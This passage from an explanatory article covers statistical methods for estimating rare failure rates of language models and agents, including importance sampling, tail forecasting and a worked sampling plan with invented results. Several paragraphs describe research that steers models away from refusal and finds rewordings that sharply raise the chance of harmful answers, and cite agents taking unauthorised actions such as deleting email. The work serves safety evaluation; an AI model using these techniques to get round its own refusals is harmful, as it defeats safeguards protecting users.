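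The formula requires the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure, but a rough guess is enough. Any share between 5 and 25% keeps the overall error at about 60% or less. The previous release's rates are a reasonable first guess.

If a developer mainly wants to estimate the difference in failure rate between noisy turns and other turns, the best split changes to 88% of tests on noisy turns, because the traffic shares drop out of the formula and a / (1 − a) becomes √50.

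Stratification reduces the number of tests needed, but the sample must still be large. Reducing the overall error to 20% takes about 800,000 tests with the best split, compared with 1.26 million with uniform sampling. Most of the 800,000 are needed for clean traffic, where the failures are rarest.

### What happens if the 2% is wrong

The correction depends on knowing how common noisy turns are. If the developer assumes a share Ŵ and the true share is W, the estimate is off on average by

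(Ŵ − W) × (p₁ − p₂).

If noisy turns really make up 4% of traffic, the true overall rate is 2.96 per 100,000, but the estimate still centres on 1.98, a third too low. If they make up 1%, the true rate is 1.49 and the estimate is a third too high. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this bias. A uniform sample, such as an ordinary replay, avoids it.

The share of badly degraded turns is much easier to measure than the failure rate, because nobody has to run the model or judge a response. If 2% of 10,000 randomly chosen turns are badly degraded, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, which adds only about 0.07 per 100,000 to the uncertainty of the overall rate. Bias is a more likely problem, either from unrepresentative logs or from applying different standards of "badly degraded" to the logs and to the test.

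Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies ideas from older software testing to this problem. One is the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs a system receives in use. Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles when the input frequencies are uncertain. In the paper's example, a developer who knows only that between 1% and 4% of turns are noisy should report a range of 1.49 to 2.96, along with the sampling error.

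### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends the same correction from a few groups to every individual input. The tester draws inputs from a distribution Q that contains many likely failures, instead of from the natural distribution P, and calculates

r = (1/n) Σ f(x_i) × P(x_i) / Q(x_i),

where f(x_i) is 1 if the model fails on input x_i and 0 otherwise.

Engineers use this technique to test self-driving cars in simulation, because crashes are too rare to study through normal driving. For example, they can make other cars cut in more often than on real roads. If a sharp cut-in happened on one real trip in 1,000 and the simulator included one in half of its trips, each crash on such a trip would count as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 crashes.

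Zhao points out that adjacent miles of driving share the same weather and traffic, so they are not independent tests. Turns in one phone call share the same background noise, so they are not independent either. Engineers can measure how often cars cut in at a given distance and speed, but nobody knows the natural probability of a particular misspelt sentence. Importance sampling is therefore easier to apply to the settings of artificial noise, such as type, loudness and position, than to the words people type.

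Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested language models on arithmetic problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Failures were heavily concentrated on particular values. In one problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, involved the fraction 2/7. The paper's method starts by sampling values uniformly, gradually shifts towards those that appear in failures, and then corrects for this shift with the weights above.

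This reduced the number of runs needed for the same precision by a factor of up to 156. In another case, where each result was a majority vote over four answers, the reduction was only 3.7-fold, rising to 16-fold with sixteen answers. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves the systematic ones. Safety failures may be less concentrated, since a single bad answer can do harm even if the model usually refuses.

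The search also needs some failures to start from. If a round produces none, the sampling distribution stays the same. Kim and colleagues reported no results for combinations of model and problem with too few failures. A developer could start with much louder noise than users experience and reduce it gradually.

If Q almost never includes an input that causes failures, that input will have an enormous weight when it appears. Kim and colleagues limit the weights by mixing some natural samples into Q. If 10% of the draws come from P, no weight can exceed 10. But as Zhao notes, weights can't correct for inputs the test leaves out entirely. A test without calls from trains can't measure how often those calls cause failures.

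The number of failures found in a stress test is a poor guide to risk unless each failure is weighted by how often it would occur in normal use. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure in 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period.

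### The chance of failure on a single input

A model that samples its words at random may fail on an input only once in 10,000 attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when randomly sampled 10,000 times per request.

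To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

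They also had another model rewrite each request in 25 ordinary ways, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewrite. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect, and the rewrites contained no typing errors. Still, if ordinary rewording can change the chance this much, a noise test needs many different requests, not just many kinds of noise applied to a few.

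This method requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models without extended reasoning, so it is unclear how well the method works for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

### Forecasting the worst input

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses the chance of failure on each tested query to predict the highest chance among a much larger number of queries. It converts each chance p into a score,

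ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and takes the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that for many distributions the top scores lie close to a line:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.

The developer fits a and b and extends the line to the share 1/n to forecast the worst of n queries.

Suppose the line through the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 queries passes through p = 0.1% for the top 1% of queries and p = 1% for the top 0.1%. The value of −ln p then falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or to two thirds of what it was. Because the line is straight, every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the value by two thirds again. This gives 3.07 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 2.05 for the worst of 100,000, which correspond to failure chances of 4.6% and 13%, well above that of any query in the test.

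The main tests used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. The researchers did not test forecasts for the billions of queries that a large product receives.

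Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

Angell and colleagues used their own estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries, with good results. But they put 30% of 7,725 rewritten requests in the test set and 70% in the simulated deployment, so the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test set. They also split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request were probably in both sets.

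Both methods assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even when the test is a fair sample, noisy input can make the forecast wrong. If 2% of turns are noisy, a test of 100 turns contains about two noisy ones, so about eight or more of the ten highest scores come from ordinary turns. The line then mostly describes ordinary turns, while the worst cases in deployment may all be noisy. It is safer to fit noisy turns separately, so that a service expecting five million turns, 2% of them noisy, would forecast the worst of 100,000 noisy turns.

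Separate fitting also handles a change in the share of noisy turns, because the developer only has to change n. But it can't handle a new kind of noise. For example, a server outage may send thousands of agents the same unfamiliar error in one afternoon, or a new phone may cut off the first syllable of every sentence.

### Estimators for even rarer outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often random input would make a particular token a model's top choice, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each of three tiny models on about 4.3 billion random inputs per input type. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls.

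One approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token. The other, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find one. Its best version splits the model's internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate on average, and both beat ordinary sampling.

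These methods are far from usable for noise tests on current products. Their inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, but errors in a garbled message depend on the surrounding words. The failures that matter also involve generating many tokens, and often taking several actions.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that input searches often return an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, while recombining internal states tends to overestimate. Their alternative is multilevel splitting, which divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. If 10% of samples reach a first level of severity, 10% of those reach a second, and so on, the probability of reaching the fifth level is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Multilevel splitting had the lowest error in two of three small models when underestimates and overestimates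 counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety decision, recombining internal states did better.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied a similar splitting method to twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. Outside researchers can use the method because it needs only the models' answers. However, it generates prompts by turning random numbers into tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not show how often failures occur in real use. The method also needs a failure that comes in degrees, such as the excessively long answers and repetition they measured. The number of invented words in a transcript might work too, but "deleted an email without permission" has no obvious intermediate levels.

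Other recent work tries to make it easier to find failures that arise from the model's own sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly allocate more samples to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which is motivated by long-running agents, samples from a version of the model with weaker safety training, then weights the samples to correct for the difference.

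Methods that deliberately produce failures can be dangerous if the failures have real effects, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out. A developer should use these methods only on agents with simulated tools.

### A sampling plan

This plan uses about 100,000 tests and assumes that roughly 2% of turns are noisy.

1. Choose one kind of failure, the unit to count (such as a user turn or an hour of listening) and the highest acceptable rate. Do this before running the test.
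2. Draw 10,000 recent turns at random and classify how degraded each one is.
3. Draw 13,000 badly degraded turns and 87,000 others at random, from as many different conversations as possible. Change the split if the expected failure rates are very different from the example.
4. Replay each turn once. Replay repaired versions of the noisy turns as well, but use these only to measure the effect of noise.
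5. Have people read every flagged response, and measure how many known failures the grader catches in each group.
6. If the budget allows, run 1,000 noisy turns at least 100 times each and forecast the worst case. If fewer than ten of them ever fail, more runs are necessary.
7. Search for further failures with harsher noise. Report these as examples, and leave them out of the rate unless their weights are known.

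The table shows what to report, with invented results.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System tested | Versions of the model, speech recogniser, summariser and grader; dates of the traffic |
| Failure and unit | Unauthorised action, per user turn |
| Share of noisy turns | 2.0% (95% interval 1.7 to 2.3%) |
| Noisy turns | 6 failures in 13,000 (46 per 100,000) |
| Other turns | 1 failure in 87,000 (1.1 per 100,000) |
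| Known failures the grader caught | 90% in both groups |
| Overall rate | 2.0 per 100,000, or 2.3 after allowing for missed failures |
| Upper 95% limit | 9.2 per 100,000 |
| Not covered | Attachments, kinds of noise missing from the logs, later turns |

A simple, cautious way to get the upper limit is to calculate a 97.5% limit for each group, which here gives 100 and 6.4 per 100,000. Weighting these by their shares of traffic gives 8.3, and dividing by the grader's 90% catch rate gives 9.2. This leaves out the smaller uncertainties in the traffic share and the catch rate.

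Zhao recommends basing the decision on the upper limit. If the highest acceptable rate were 5 per 100,000, this model would not pass, even though its estimated rate is less than half that. Failing would mean that the developer needs more evidence, not that the test had shown the model to be too dangerous.

The report should also convert the rate into an expected number of failures. At 2.3 failures per 100,000 turns, ten million turns a day would produce about 230 failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends repeating this calculation with narrower and broader definitions of failure, such as harmful answers only, then all answers that fail to refuse, then garbled output as well. The developer should repeat the test when the model, the surrounding software or the grader changes, or when the logs show that the noise has changed.
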